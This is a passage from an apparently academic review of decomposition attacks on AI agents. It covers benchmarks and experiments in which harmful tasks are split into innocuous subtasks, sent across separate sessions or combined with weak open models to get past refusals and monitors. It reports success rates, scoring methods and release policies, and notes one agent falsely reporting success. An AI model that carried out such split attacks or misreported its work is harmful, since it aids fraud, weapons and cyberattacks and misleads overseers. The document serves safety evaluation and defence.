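A language model may split tasks in a narrow or clumsy way, so some researchers ask people to do it. To supplement MT-AgentRisk, Li and colleagues recruited four specialists in attacking AI systems. Each split 25 existing tasks by hand, told only to make the attacks as likely to succeed as possible. None had seen the automatically generated versions. Testing a defence on a set like this should show whether it stops only model-written attacks, although 100 tasks from four people cover a limited range of styles.

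Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, used experts differently, keeping the pieces fixed and varying how they were delivered. Nine models received the same pieces all in one prompt, over several turns of a conversation, or in separate sessions with no shared history. With two scenarios and 20 runs of each combination, there were 1,080 runs. Because the pieces and the planning are identical in all three conditions, the design isolates the effect of separation much better than a comparison with a bluntly worded whole task. Its weakness is that the results depend on only two decompositions, and a different expert might have written better or worse ones.

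Separate sessions hide the purpose of the subtasks, which makes refusal less likely, but they can also deprive the agent of information it needs to do the work. In one DecompBench task, an agent misread a reply and passed on the wrong value. Every later subtask used that value, and the agent reported success throughout although it had made none of the required changes. Someone who looked only at the success rate might attribute this failure to the agent's safety training.

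Isak and Dressman therefore sorted failures into refusals and cases where a later session lacked what it needed. A language model did the sorting and put anything that wasn't a clear refusal into the second group. That group would therefore include evasive or useless answers from a model that was avoiding the task without openly refusing, so the method may undercount safe behaviour. Kothamasu and colleagues sorted capability failures more finely, into eight causes including lost information, and found that no single cause accounted for more than 30 percent of any agent's capability failures.

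Testers can measure how much of an attack's success depends on the agent's missing memory by restoring that memory. Steinberg and Gal repeated their test with all three requests in one continuing session. They conclude that lost context explains about half of the gap between split and whole tasks for the median agent. But in their own figures for the four agents that also received whole tasks, restoring the memory closed only 4 to 35 percent of the gap. Most of these agents' extra willingness to carry out split tasks remained when they could read all the requests, so a test that clears the history measures more than the effect of forgetting.

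### Security exercises as safe stand-ins

All these tests require someone to write out harmful tasks, which is itself a risk in some fields. Brown and colleagues, in their 2026 work on distributed attacks, instead used capture-the-flag exercises, where participants break into a deliberately vulnerable practice system and recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. Students and professionals train with these exercises, which harm nobody.

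The researchers declared the exercises off-limits by giving their monitor a policy that forbids exploiting the practice systems but allows ordinary programming and defensive security work. They made clear that they were not proposing this rule for real services. The arrangement is practical because the tasks are realistic and hard, many already exist, and recovering the flag is an unambiguous sign of success.

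However, researchers can't learn much about refusal training from a rule invented for the experiment, because nobody trained the agent to follow it. GPT-5.2 solved some of the exercises when the researchers asked it directly. The design is better suited to testing monitors, but it still differs from monitoring a real service. In one experiment, the monitor had to decide whether an agent was working on a cybersecurity task or an ordinary software task. It could do that by recognising the subject, but on a real service many legitimate security professionals work on the same subject as attackers.

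For the test in which people attacked their monitor, Brown and colleagues chose tasks that GPT-5.2 could solve and that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, generally could not, so that there would be some uplift from GPT-5.2 to measure. But the uplift depends on which open model the attacker has. In a separate trial with ten hard exercises, the open-weight model GLM-5 solved 90 percent alone, and it did no better when it could delegate disguised subtasks to GPT-5.2. Whenever a stronger open model appears, testers need to check again whether it can solve the tasks alone, or a benchmark will gradually fill up with tasks that attackers have no need to split.

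### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

DecompBench and MOSAIC-Bench give every agent the same fixed list of subtasks, however it responds. This makes results easy to compare, but a real attacker would reword a request that the agent refused and repair a step that went wrong. When Brown and colleagues tested both approaches on 12 security exercises, an orchestrator that chose each subtask after seeing the previous result succeeded in more than twice as many runs as one that followed a fixed list. Success rates from fixed lists therefore probably understate what a persistent attacker could achieve.

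Some tests adapt to the agent as they run. *Helpful to a Fault* introduces a system called STING, which starts from a step-by-step plan and follows up according to the agent's replies, while other models track which phases are complete. In *AgentLAB* (2026), the attacking system also writes each prompt in response to the agent or to an internal judge.

Adaptive tests are closer to real attacks, but their results are harder to interpret. Each agent receives a different sequence of requests, and its score depends partly on the skill of the attacking model. AgentLAB's attacker may also persuade the agent to take the next step, so a success might result more from persuasion than from splitting the task. To attribute it to decomposition, a tester would have to check that each request the attacker sent was still harmless on its own.

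### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The definition of success can change a result as much as the choice of tasks. In the invented batch of ten tasks, six passed every checkpoint, so the success rate is 60 percent by DecompBench's definition. Isak and Dressman award points for parts of the goal and count a run as successful at 50 percent of the points. If exactly half is enough, the three half-finished tasks would also count, and the rate would be 90 percent. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* counts an attack as successful unless the agent's final response is a refusal. By that definition the rate would be at least 90 percent, and 100 percent if the agent declined an early subtask of the remaining task but accepted the last one.

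Isak and Dressman use the lower threshold because, under a strict criterion, an attacker who obtains most of a harmful product counts the same as one who obtains nothing, even though the first is better off. They acknowledge that the 50 percent threshold is a convention. A final reply that doesn't refuse is a much weaker sign of harm, because the agent may have accomplished nothing.

Testers often leave these decisions to another language model, which makes its own mistakes. In DecompBench, simple rules decide 74.9 percent of the checkpoints, and GPT-4o helps judge the rest. On a sample of 150 checkpoints that GPT-4o helped judge, it agreed with one of the researchers 91.3 percent of the time. Each task has about one such checkpoint, so a person would dispute GPT-4o's verdict in roughly one task in eleven. That level of disagreement is tolerable when the difference between conditions is large,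 but it could easily reverse a close ranking of two agents.

Li and colleagues checked MT-AgentRisk's judge, GPT-4.1, on a sample of 309 runs that it had marked as complete. Keyword rules confirmed 294 of them and human reviewers confirmed 289, so the judge seldom marked a run as complete when it wasn't. The check can't show how many completed runs the judge missed, because the sample contained no runs that it had marked as refused or failed.

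Scoring rules can also award points for products the agent never made. In one of Isak and Dressman's scenarios, two of the eight points are for the absence of certain text from the finished products. The judge found that GPT-5.6 Sol produced neither product in any of 60 runs, yet awarded it each of these points in 21.7 percent of them. Two points are too few to reach the success threshold, so this didn't turn any of that model's failures into successes, but it could push another model's borderline run over the threshold. Scoring a product's qualities only when the product exists would fix the problem.

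Steinberg and Gal use a program that tries to exploit the finished application, so they don't need a model judge. They repeated 100 of the reported successes by hand and confirmed all of them. However, the program tries only one exploit, so it could miss a different flaw that the agent introduced. Few kinds of harm can be tested this way. For example, a program can check whether a file reached the wrong server, but not whether a forged letter would fool its recipient.

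### Releasing the test data

A good decomposition test is also a collection of attacks that work. Other researchers need the tasks to check the results and build defences, but an attacker could learn from them how to disguise a goal. Kothamasu and colleagues chose gated access through Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, with terms of use and advice on defence and monitoring. Gating usually works as it does for *GuidedBench*, a collection of prompts for testing jailbreaks, where users must log in, review the conditions and say briefly how they plan to use the data. This leaves a record and deters casual misuse, but it would hardly stop someone prepared to lie.

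Li and colleagues released their tasks and code but published only part of the prompt that converts a harmful task into a conversation. This is somewhat reasonable, because a list of tasks helps an attacker only with the goals on it, while a conversion method can produce new attacks. But withholding part of the prompt makes it harder for others to check whether the conversions are representative.

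Steinberg and Gal published everything needed to run their test, including the requests and the exploit programs. They argue that capable attackers can already carry out such attacks and that defenders lacked a reliable way to measure them. Their attacks target practice applications on the tester's own machine, using invented credentials and no undisclosed flaws in real products. They acknowledge that the release makes such attacks slightly easier to design. Their argument for publishing is more persuasive for flaws in practice software than for tasks whose completed steps are dangerous anywhere. For those tasks, the security exercises that Brown and colleagues used are safer, though they are less useful for testing what an agent will refuse.

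## How often agents complete harmful tasks given in pieces

Six of the seven agents that Kothamasu and colleagues ran on DecompBench refused 88.3 to 96.4 percent of the harmful tasks when given them whole. When the same tasks were split into subtasks, these six refused 5.5 to 16.6 percent and completed 42.7 to 68.3 percent. Splitting also helps attackers in other tests, but usually by much less.

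### Results on DecompBench

All figures in the table are percentages of the 253 tasks. A task counts as completed only if it passes every checkpoint.

| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split | Attempted but not completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 | 26.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 | 26.5 |
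| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 | 41.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 35.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 | 66.1 |

The GPT models come from OpenAI and the Claude models from Anthropic. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3-Coder-30B are open models, which anyone can download. The figures for GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-30B are averages of three runs. A single run of 253 tasks has a standard error of at most about three percentage points, far smaller than the differences between whole and split tasks. Splitting tasks also reduced refusals in all eight categories of harm for every agent, so the result doesn't depend on one category.

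Qwen3-Coder-30B was unusual in refusing less than a quarter of the tasks it was given whole, but splitting the tasks still doubled its success rate, from 15.7 to 32.0 percent. Fewer refusals could explain some of this increase, but probably not all of it. Among the tasks it didn't refuse, it completed about 21 percent of the whole ones and 33 percent of the split ones. This fits the suspicion that a list of subtasks also helps an agent by giving it a plan, although the tasks it refused may have differed in difficulty from the rest.

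Many of the attacks that failed to complete the harmful task still completed part of it. Claude Opus 5 completed 42.7 percent of the split tasks but passed 61.9 percent of all checkpoints. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 48.2 and 70.2 percent.

However, these checkpoint figures need some discounting. When given whole tasks, Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4 percent of them but still passed 13.7 percent of the checkpoints. The 3.6 percent of tasks it didn't refuse can hardly account for that. Either some checkpoint conditions were already met before the agent started, or the agent did some of the work before refusing.

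### Why split attacks fail

When a split attack failed, the agent had usually tried to carry it out. Refusals accounted for only 2.8 to 32.1 percent of the failed split tasks, depending on the agent. The rest were capability failures, in which the agent made mistakes, ran out of steps or produced something too unconvincing to pass. For four of the seven agents, the most common cause was misuse of a service, such as a malformed command. One agent had worked out what to write to a database but kept mistyping the request until it reached its step limit.

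Split attacks will probably succeed more often as agents become more competent. If refusals had stayed the same and every other failed attempt had succeeded, the success rate would have been 83 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, 85 percent for Claude Opus 5 and over 90 percent for each of the other models. Among GPT-5-mini's capability failures, 57 percent first went wrong in the last third of the subtasks, so many of these attacks had nearly finished.

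The results so far don't show that more capable models complete more split tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate was 20 percentage points lower than GPT-5-mini's, and Claude Opus 5's was 25 points lower than Claude Haiku 4.5's. More frequent refusals explain about 11 points of the first gap and 8 of the second, and more frequent capability failures explain the rest.

Kothamasu and colleagues attribute these extra failures to "overthinking" from reading the transcripts, but they don't say how often it occurred or exactly what the agents were thinking about. If the agents were merely overcomplicating simple jobs, later models may stop doing so. If some of them were hesitating because the work seemed suspicious, the failures are partly a safety behaviour and might persist. The refusal rate doesn't capture this behaviour, because the category "capability failure" includes every failure short of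 an explicit refusal.

Newer models may also refuse split tasks more often. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 9.1 percent of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 16.6 percent and still attempted about five in six.

### The same pieces, delivered in three ways

The experiment that Isak and Dressman published in August 2026 comes closer than DecompBench to measuring the effect of separation alone. They tested two scenarios, one involving online fraud and the other a makeshift weapon. A run succeeded if it earned at least half of the available points.

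Across the 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7 percent when all the pieces were sent in one prompt, 26 percent when they were spread over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4 percent when each was sent in a new session. The 95 percent confidence intervals don't overlap, but the runs tested only two decompositions, so the results are weak evidence about attacks on other goals.

Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures as the pieces moved further apart, as we would expect if separation works by hiding the task's purpose.

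The increase of about 19 points is much smaller than most of the increases in DecompBench, partly because it starts from a higher baseline. A single prompt made up of mildly worded pieces succeeded 18.7 percent of the time, while the bluntly worded whole tasks in DecompBench almost never succeeded. The two experiments use different tasks and criteria, so one result can't be subtracted from the other. But a fair part of the increase in DecompBench probably comes from the milder wording and the ready-made plan, and would remain even if the agent could read all the subtasks together.

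Splitting did not meaningfully help against two of the nine models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. Isak and Dressman suggest that these models strike a different balance between capability and safety on the two scenarios. The lack of effect doesn't mean the models are safe, since Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the main item in the fraud scenario in 46.7 percent of its runs across all three ways of delivering the pieces, more than any other model except GPT-5-mini. Splitting may have added little because the model already did much of the harmful task without it.

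The average also includes GPT-5.6 Sol, which never scored enough points to reach the success threshold in either scenario, however the pieces were delivered. Without that model, the average for separate sessions would be about 42 percent.

### The conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol

The same model completed 48.2 percent of the split tasks in DecompBench but almost none in Isak and Dressman's study. Neither paper discusses this odd conflict, so any explanation has to be inferred.

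The difference in scoring can't explain the gap between the two results, because it should have the opposite effect. DecompBench requires an agent to pass every checkpoint, while the other experiment required only half the points.

The type of harm is a more likely explanation. Most DecompBench tasks involve changing records, files and permissions in a simulated workplace, and these operations are also part of ordinary office work. Weapons and fraud against a named person are more familiar subjects for safety training. Some steps in the fraud scenario are also nearly objectionable on their own, whereas guard models allowed about 97 percent of the DecompBench subtasks.

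Claude Haiku 4.5 responded very differently to two kinds of harm, which provides some support for this explanation. It completed 68.1 percent of the split tasks in DecompBench, but in 60 runs of the fraud scenario it never made either of the two products in the rubric. In the weapon scenario, where it was reached in the same way, it earned each point in 24 to 43 percent of runs.

This seems insufficient for GPT-5.6 Sol, though. The weapon scenario gives one point for a textbook science calculation, which the other eight models supplied in 34.5 to 85 percent of their runs. GPT-5.6 Sol never supplied it, even though the question was asked in a separate session in a third of the runs. The model attempted five-sixths of the split tasks in DecompBench, so it would be strange for it to refuse this calculation every time out of caution.

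The results may therefore depend on how the researchers accessed the model. Isak and Dressman reached all nine models through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, while Kothamasu and colleagues used external programming interfaces for the closed models. Copilot may have added its own instructions or filters, or may have worked badly with this model. A refusal, a filter and a technical fault would all produce the same zeros. Rerunning the two scenarios through OpenAI's own interface would be an easy way to check whether Copilot was responsible.

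Until someone does that, the DecompBench result is the better guide to how GPT-5.6 Sol handles split office tasks, because it covers 253 of them. The other result shows that at least two attacks failed against the model in one product. Isak and Dressman warn that their data can't be used to rank individual models.

### Two other tests of agents

MT-AgentRisk, which keeps all the requests in one conversation, shows a smaller effect. Li and colleagues tested six models and found that splitting single requests into sequences raised the completion rate for harmful tasks by an average of 16 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest increase, from 44.7 to about 72 percent. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the smallest, 8.8 points, but it already completed about 80 percent of the single requests, so its rate had little room to rise. GPT-5.2 rose by 14.2 points to 51 percent, the lowest of the six rates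 for sequences.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 69.4 percent of the true decompositions and 73.2 percent of the sequences that only add a layer of indirection. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on the same test, which permits a more direct comparison.

| Agent | MT-AgentRisk, completed whole | MT-AgentRisk, completed as a sequence | DecompBench, completed whole | DecompBench, completed split |
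|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 32.6 | 48.5 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.8 | 44.7 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 29.6 | 50.7 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

GPT-5-mini refused 24.4 percent of the MT-AgentRisk sequences and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 19.5 percent, but they refused about 6 percent of the split tasks in DecompBench. Kothamasu and colleagues suggest that the harmful purpose is less visible in the DecompBench subtasks because they designed the tasks to be split. This is plausible, but they also cleared the history between subtasks, which by itself makes the purpose harder to recognise.

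DecompBench also uses goals that divide neatly into steps, and it words the whole tasks bluntly. Both choices widen the gap between results for tasks given whole and tasks given in pieces, so an attacker with a particular goal should expect a smaller advantage from splitting it.

Skilled people can split tasks very effectively, however. When four specialists split 100 tasks by hand, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 93 percent of them, compared with 39 percent when it was given the same tasks whole. How much better the specialists are than a model at splitting tasks is unclear. Model-written sequences had a completion rate of 72 percent on the full test but 88 percent on another set of 100 tasks, which Li and colleagues describe as a random sample of the full test. A random sample of that size should rarely differ from the full set by 16 points, so this one may be unrepresentative.

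The number of pieces may also make a difference. When Li and colleagues split 70 tasks more finely, into ten turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 14.3 to 58.6 percent. In DecompBench, tasks with more subtasks weren't consistently easier or harder to complete. The first result is more informative about splitting because it compares the same tasks split differently, while DecompBench compares different tasks. However, the length of the conversations may also have affected the first result.

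In *Helpful to a Fault*, adaptive, step-by-step attacks led to substantially higher completion of illicit tasks than single prompts did. The scenarios came from AgentHarm, an existing collection of harmful agent tasks. For coding agents, Isak and Dressman cite success rates of 53 to 86 percent on the split requests in MOSAIC-Bench.

*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 356 workplace tasks, some from malicious users and others from innocent ones. The malicious users stated their harmful requests in full, so the benchmark doesn't measure splitting, though it is sometimes grouped with tests that do. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4 behaved unsafely in 49 percent of the tasks in which they got far enough to face a risk, and agents using o3-mini did so in 73 percent. Both are older models.

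The test is still useful for measuring what agents do when harmful tasks aren't split. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three agents on 99 of its tasks in which the user is malicious. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 30.3 percent, GPT-5-mini 58.6 percent and Qwen3-Coder-30B 65.7 percent. An attacker may therefore not need to split the task for some goals. GPT-5-mini completed none of the whole tasks in DecompBench, so a low success rate on whole tasks in one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on other harmful tasks.

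Vijayvargiya and colleagues also give a reason to distrust scores from model judges. In a sample of 100 runs, human reviewers labelled 71.7 percent unsafe, while GPT-4.1 labelled only 35.9 percent unsafe. GPT-4.1 often missed cases where the agent acted on a harmful request without saying it would. Li and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 as their judge, as did Isak and Dressman, but for different questions, so the size of the error may differ in their results.

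### What developers report

AI companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes two tests of malicious use of agents, one for coding and one for operating a computer. The coding test has 61 prompts that violate company policy and 61 that are sensitive but permitted, each repeated ten times. The computer-use test has 112 harmful tasks, covering surveillance, harmful content and abuse at scale.

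| Model | Malicious coding prompts refused | Permitted coding prompts completed | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.0 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.4 | 91.6 | 84.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.3 | 99.6 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.4 | 99.8 | 81.7 |

Anthropic doesn't report results for either test with the same harmful tasks split into pieces. The refusal rates it does report are close to Claude Opus 5's 96.4 percent on whole tasks in DecompBench, which fell to 14.6 percent when the tasks were split. The card's high figures mainly concern people who state what they want, but a reader could easily take them as evidence about determined attackers.

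The permitted prompts are arguably more relevant to decomposition, because a well-made subtask looks like one of them. Claude Opus 5 helped with 99.8 percent of them, which is what legitimate users want but also suggests how readily it would help with a piece of an attack. Claude Sonnet 5 refused slightly more of the malicious coding prompts but completed 8 percentage points fewer of the permitted ones. If the two results are connected, that is a large loss of legitimate help for a small increase in refusals.

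In one of the card's tests with several steps, a simulated user escalates towards a harmful request about elections. Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 91 percent of 120 conversations. Anthropic observed that the model had become better at recognising when a harmless-looking piece of a request could serve a harmful purpose. For example, it declined to write reactions to a debate in the voices of invented people, because someone could use them to fake public opinion. An agent would need this ability to resist decomposition, but the evidence for it is anecdotal, and the test involves conversation without tools.

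In another test, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the guarded model. The attacker has a concrete hacking goal, learns when a safeguard blocks it, and can go back to an earlier point and try something else. Anthropic reports a very low success rate. Outside testers spent about 100 hours trying to get past the safeguards and completed one of the example tasks.

An attacker with 400 calls can presumably split a task, so this result is moderately reassuring about hacking, where the company runs dedicated classifiers. But it combines every tactic the attacker tried, so it doesn't show how often the attacker used decomposition or how well that worked. It also doesn't cover subjects such as falsified records or financial crime, which make up nearly half of DecompBench and may have no comparable classifiers.

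### Models without a result in these tests

The newest models in DecompBench are GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, and it includes no Google model. Isak and Dressman tested Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The newest models Li and colleagues tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* reuses MT-AgentRisk but covers only six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, none near the frontier. None of these four studies has results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4, Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2.

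Extrapolating to fill the gap would be risky. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which helps the attacker, but they may also refuse more subtasks. The safeguards around a model can differ too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model, with additional safeguards on Fable 5.1 in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The success rate for split tasks in those fields could therefore differ considerably between the two.

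## What an attacker gains by splitting a task

A high completion rate doesn't by itself show that splitting a task is dangerous, because an unguarded model might have done the whole task anyway. Many tests of harmful requests can't rule this out. In 2025, Brown and colleagues ran a range of models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. With a simple jailbreak, most of the models scored above 80 percent, and even fairly weak ones did well.

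Brown and colleagues therefore measure uplift as a difference between two success rates on the same tasks:

uplift = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

where *r*(attack) is the attacker's success rate with the strong model's help and *r*(weak) is the success rate of the weak, unguarded model alone. Suppose an attack succeeds on 60 percent of tasks. If the weak model alone manages 5 percent, the uplift is 55 points. If it manages 55 percent, the uplift is 5 points, although the attack looks just as successful.

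A sensible attacker would use the best weak model available, so a fair test should too.

### Combining weak and strong models

Jones and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 and tested it on four kinds of task. In the largest experiment, the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security flaw. A strong model wrote the program without being told about the flaw, and a weak model then added the flaw. The experiment covered 300 combinations of program and flaw, and GPT-4 judged whether each result worked and contained the flaw. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the five weak models.

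| Weak model | Alone, one request | Alone, task split | With Claude 3 Haiku | With Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.0 | 3.3 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 24.3 | 17.0 | 42.0 | 49.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3 | 16.3 | 24.3 | 31.3 |

Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it almost always refused. The weak models almost always tried but often wrote bad code. In the column for split tasks, the same weak model did both halves. Splitting didn't help much, and the two Mistral models did worse, so the gains in the last two columns come from the strong model's work.

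The paper's headline result is the jump in Llama 2 70B's success rate from about 3 to 43 percent. This overstates what an attacker would gain, because anyone who can download Llama 2 70B can also download Mixtral, the best weak model, which succeeded 25.3 percent of the time on its own. The best combination reached 49.7 percent, which is still a substantial gain of about 24 points over Mixtral alone.

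Jones and colleagues also conclude that this kind of misuse will grow as both models improve. The evidence is stronger for improvements in the weak model, which has to be good enough to make the edit. Llama 2 13B gained almost nothing from Claude 3 Opus, while the 70B version gained a great deal. Replacing Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, with Opus, the largest, added only 4 to 8 points for the three better weak models in the table, and the smaller of these differences could be due to chance.

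Some goals don't divide neatly into harmless and malicious parts. For 130 hacking scripts, the weak model generated three related but harmless programming tasks, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. Mixtral's success rate rose from 10.8 to 21.5 percent when Claude 3 Opus solved the related tasks. This stretches the definition of decomposition, because the strong model's answers are not parts of the finished script.

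In the third experiment, the image generator DALL-E 3 drew ordinary scenes and the older Stable Diffusion edited them into explicit ones. The combination succeeded on 14 to 54 percent of prompts, depending on the type of scene, while neither model alone exceeded 12 percent. The fourth experiment tested tweets meant to lower a user's opinion of a politician. Combining models raised success by 5 percentage points when the tweets targeted one user and by 33 when the same tweets had to work on two. But GPT-4 simulated the users, so the results are weak evidence about persuading real people.

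Jones and colleagues didn't try very hard to jailbreak the strong models, and they acknowledge that better jailbreaks might have beaten their method on some tasks. Brown and colleagues add that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks in the Jones paper, so an attacker could ask those models directly.

### Questions that are hard, refused and answerable

To measure uplift properly, a tester needs tasks that the weak model can't do and that the strong model could do but refuses. Such tasks are rare. Brown and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rewrite questions about hazardous biology into 4,800 questions that were more harmful, then applied three filters.

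They first kept the 4,042 questions on which three capable and fairly compliant models agreed about the answer. Of these, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet refused 1,227. Finally, they kept questions that an ensemble of two weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs, and removed near-duplicates. Only 50 remained, about 1 percent of the original pool. (An appendix describes rounds of generation that add up to 7,500 questions, which would make it 0.7 percent.)

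With four options per question, random guessing would give at least four wrong answers out of five on about 63 percent of questions. If the weak models had known nothing, around 775 of the 1,227 questions should have survived the last filter. So the weak models apparently knew the answers to most of the questions that Claude refused, and refusing them would have done little to stop an attacker with a free model. Recognising the right option is easier than carrying out a procedure, though, so the same may not be true of practical work.

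Brown and colleagues then attacked seven strong models. In the decomposition attacks, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B wrote the subquestions, the strong model answered them, and Qwen2.5-7B chose the final answer. In an improved version, the attacker first trained Qwen2.5-7B on harmless exam questions to split questions well, then used more subquestions. Every attack could make at most twelve calls to the strong model per question. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly.

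| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Improved splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting worked much better than jailbreaks against GPT-5 and better by a smaller margin against o3. Against the other five models, jailbreaks worked about as well as splitting or better.

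A model that has become good at recognizing disguised harmful requests will refuse a jailbreak prompt, but a good subquestion contains no harmful request. Splitting is therefore most useful against models that resist jailbreaks as well as refusing plain requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered almost as few direct questions correctly as GPT-5 did, but it answered 46.7 percent correctly when jailbroken, so splitting had no edge. Splitting will probably become relatively more attractive to attackers as developers get better at stopping jailbreaks, but that prediction rests mainly on GPT-5 and on 50 questions, each worth two percentage points.

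### Scores below chance

Random guessing would get about 25 percent of these questions right. GPT-5's score of 1.3 percent therefore reflects refusals, which count as wrong answers, and even the best jailbreak's 18.7 percent is worse than guessing. An attacker whose jailbreak failed would guess or ask the weak model instead.

This makes the comparison between 18.7 and 50.6 percent somewhat unfair to the jailbreak. In the splitting attack, Qwen2.5-7B always gives a final answer, while a failed jailbreak often produces none. If all the jailbreak's misses were refusals and the attacker guessed at random on those questions, the jailbreak would score about 39 percent, and the advantage of splitting would shrink from 32 points to about 12. Some of the misses were probably wrong answers, so the true advantage should be between 12 and 32 points.

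The uplift is also smaller than the gap between 1.3 and 50.6 percent. Qwen2.5-7B scored 28 to 33 percent, depending on the number of subquestions, when it wrote the subquestions, answered them itself and chose the final answer. GPT-5's help therefore added around 17 to 23 points to this attacker's score.

Splitting also has drawbacks. The strong model never receives the real question, so it can't compare the options or notice that an important subquestion is missing, and a much weaker model draws the conclusion. This is probably why splitting lowers scores on the original, milder questions, which strong models answer willingly. The lower scores are also evidence against the idea that splitting works only by giving the models more opportunities to think, since that should have helped on the milder questions too.

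The pattern was weaker on 15 cybersecurity questions produced in the same way. The uplift was modest, partly because the strong models refused fewer of these questions.

### Better pieces from larger models

In August 2026, Liao and colleagues tested whether a stronger model supplies more useful pieces when the splitting and combining stay the same. Their theorem about excess loss suggests that it can. They took 600 harmful goals, 50 in each of twelve fields, and had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with its refusals removed turn each goal into five neutrally worded questions. Eight models answered each question in isolation, and the Qwen model combined each set of answers. Four language models then compared the results in pairs and chose the one that would be more practical help towards the goal. A result won only if at least three of the four preferred it.

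Larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families generally beat smaller ones. The judges also rated each result separately, from 0 to 1, for how convincing and specific it was. The average rose from 0.85 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.94 and 0.96 for the larger two. For Gemma 3, it rose from 0.91 to 0.95, and the two larger models scored almost the same. GPT-5.2 had the highest average, 0.98.

Outright refusals seem to reduce the attacker's gain, since they leave nothing to combine. DeepSeek's chat model refused 11.1 percent of the questions outright, at least twice the rate of any other model, and did relatively poorly in the paired comparisons. This evidence comes from only one model, though, and in the separate ratings that model was about level with the middle-sized Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models.

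Partial refusals are less effective than outright ones because the attacker can ignore the refusal and keep the information that comes with it. In a typical partial refusal, a model declines the harmful purpose and then offers information for a legitimate version of the same task. GPT-5.2 rarely refused outright but partly refused about a fifth of the questions. In the example that Liao and colleagues print, however, the supposedly neutral question still names the deceptive aim, so some of these refusals may be a response to careless splitting, and a more careful attacker might have avoided them.

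No human expert checked the judges, and they often disagreed. When they compared the largest Qwen3 model with GPT-5.2, at least three of the four judges agreed on a winner for 81 percent of the goals, but all four agreed for only 21 percent. In the separate ratings, each judge gave the maximum score to more than two-thirds of the results.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment doesn't measure uplift. Liao and colleagues didn't have the 14-billion-parameter model answer its own questions, so there is no score for the weak model alone. The smallest model they tested has 0.6 billion parameters and presumably knows much less than the 14-billion-parameter model, yet the results combined from its answers scored 0.85. Either the goals were easy or the judges rewarded text that only sounded specific. The experiment is reasonable evidence that larger models give better answers, but it doesn't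 show that attackers need them.

### Do open models make splitting unnecessary?

An attacker who can download an open model almost as good as the best guarded one has little reason to split a task. Open models' safeguards are much easier to remove, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, and nobody monitors a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

The experiments give this objection some support. Brown and colleagues used three models to decide whether a question was answerable, and two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, are open. A downloadable model could therefore probably already answer every question in the set, and the large uplift applies to an attacker who has only a small model. Brown and colleagues repeated the attack with larger open models. Qwen3-235B scored 73 percent both alone and with GPT-5's help, and 85 percent with help from Gemini 2.5, which refuses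 less. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 34 to 71 percent with GPT-5's help, but its low starting score was partly due to refusals that an attacker could have trained away.

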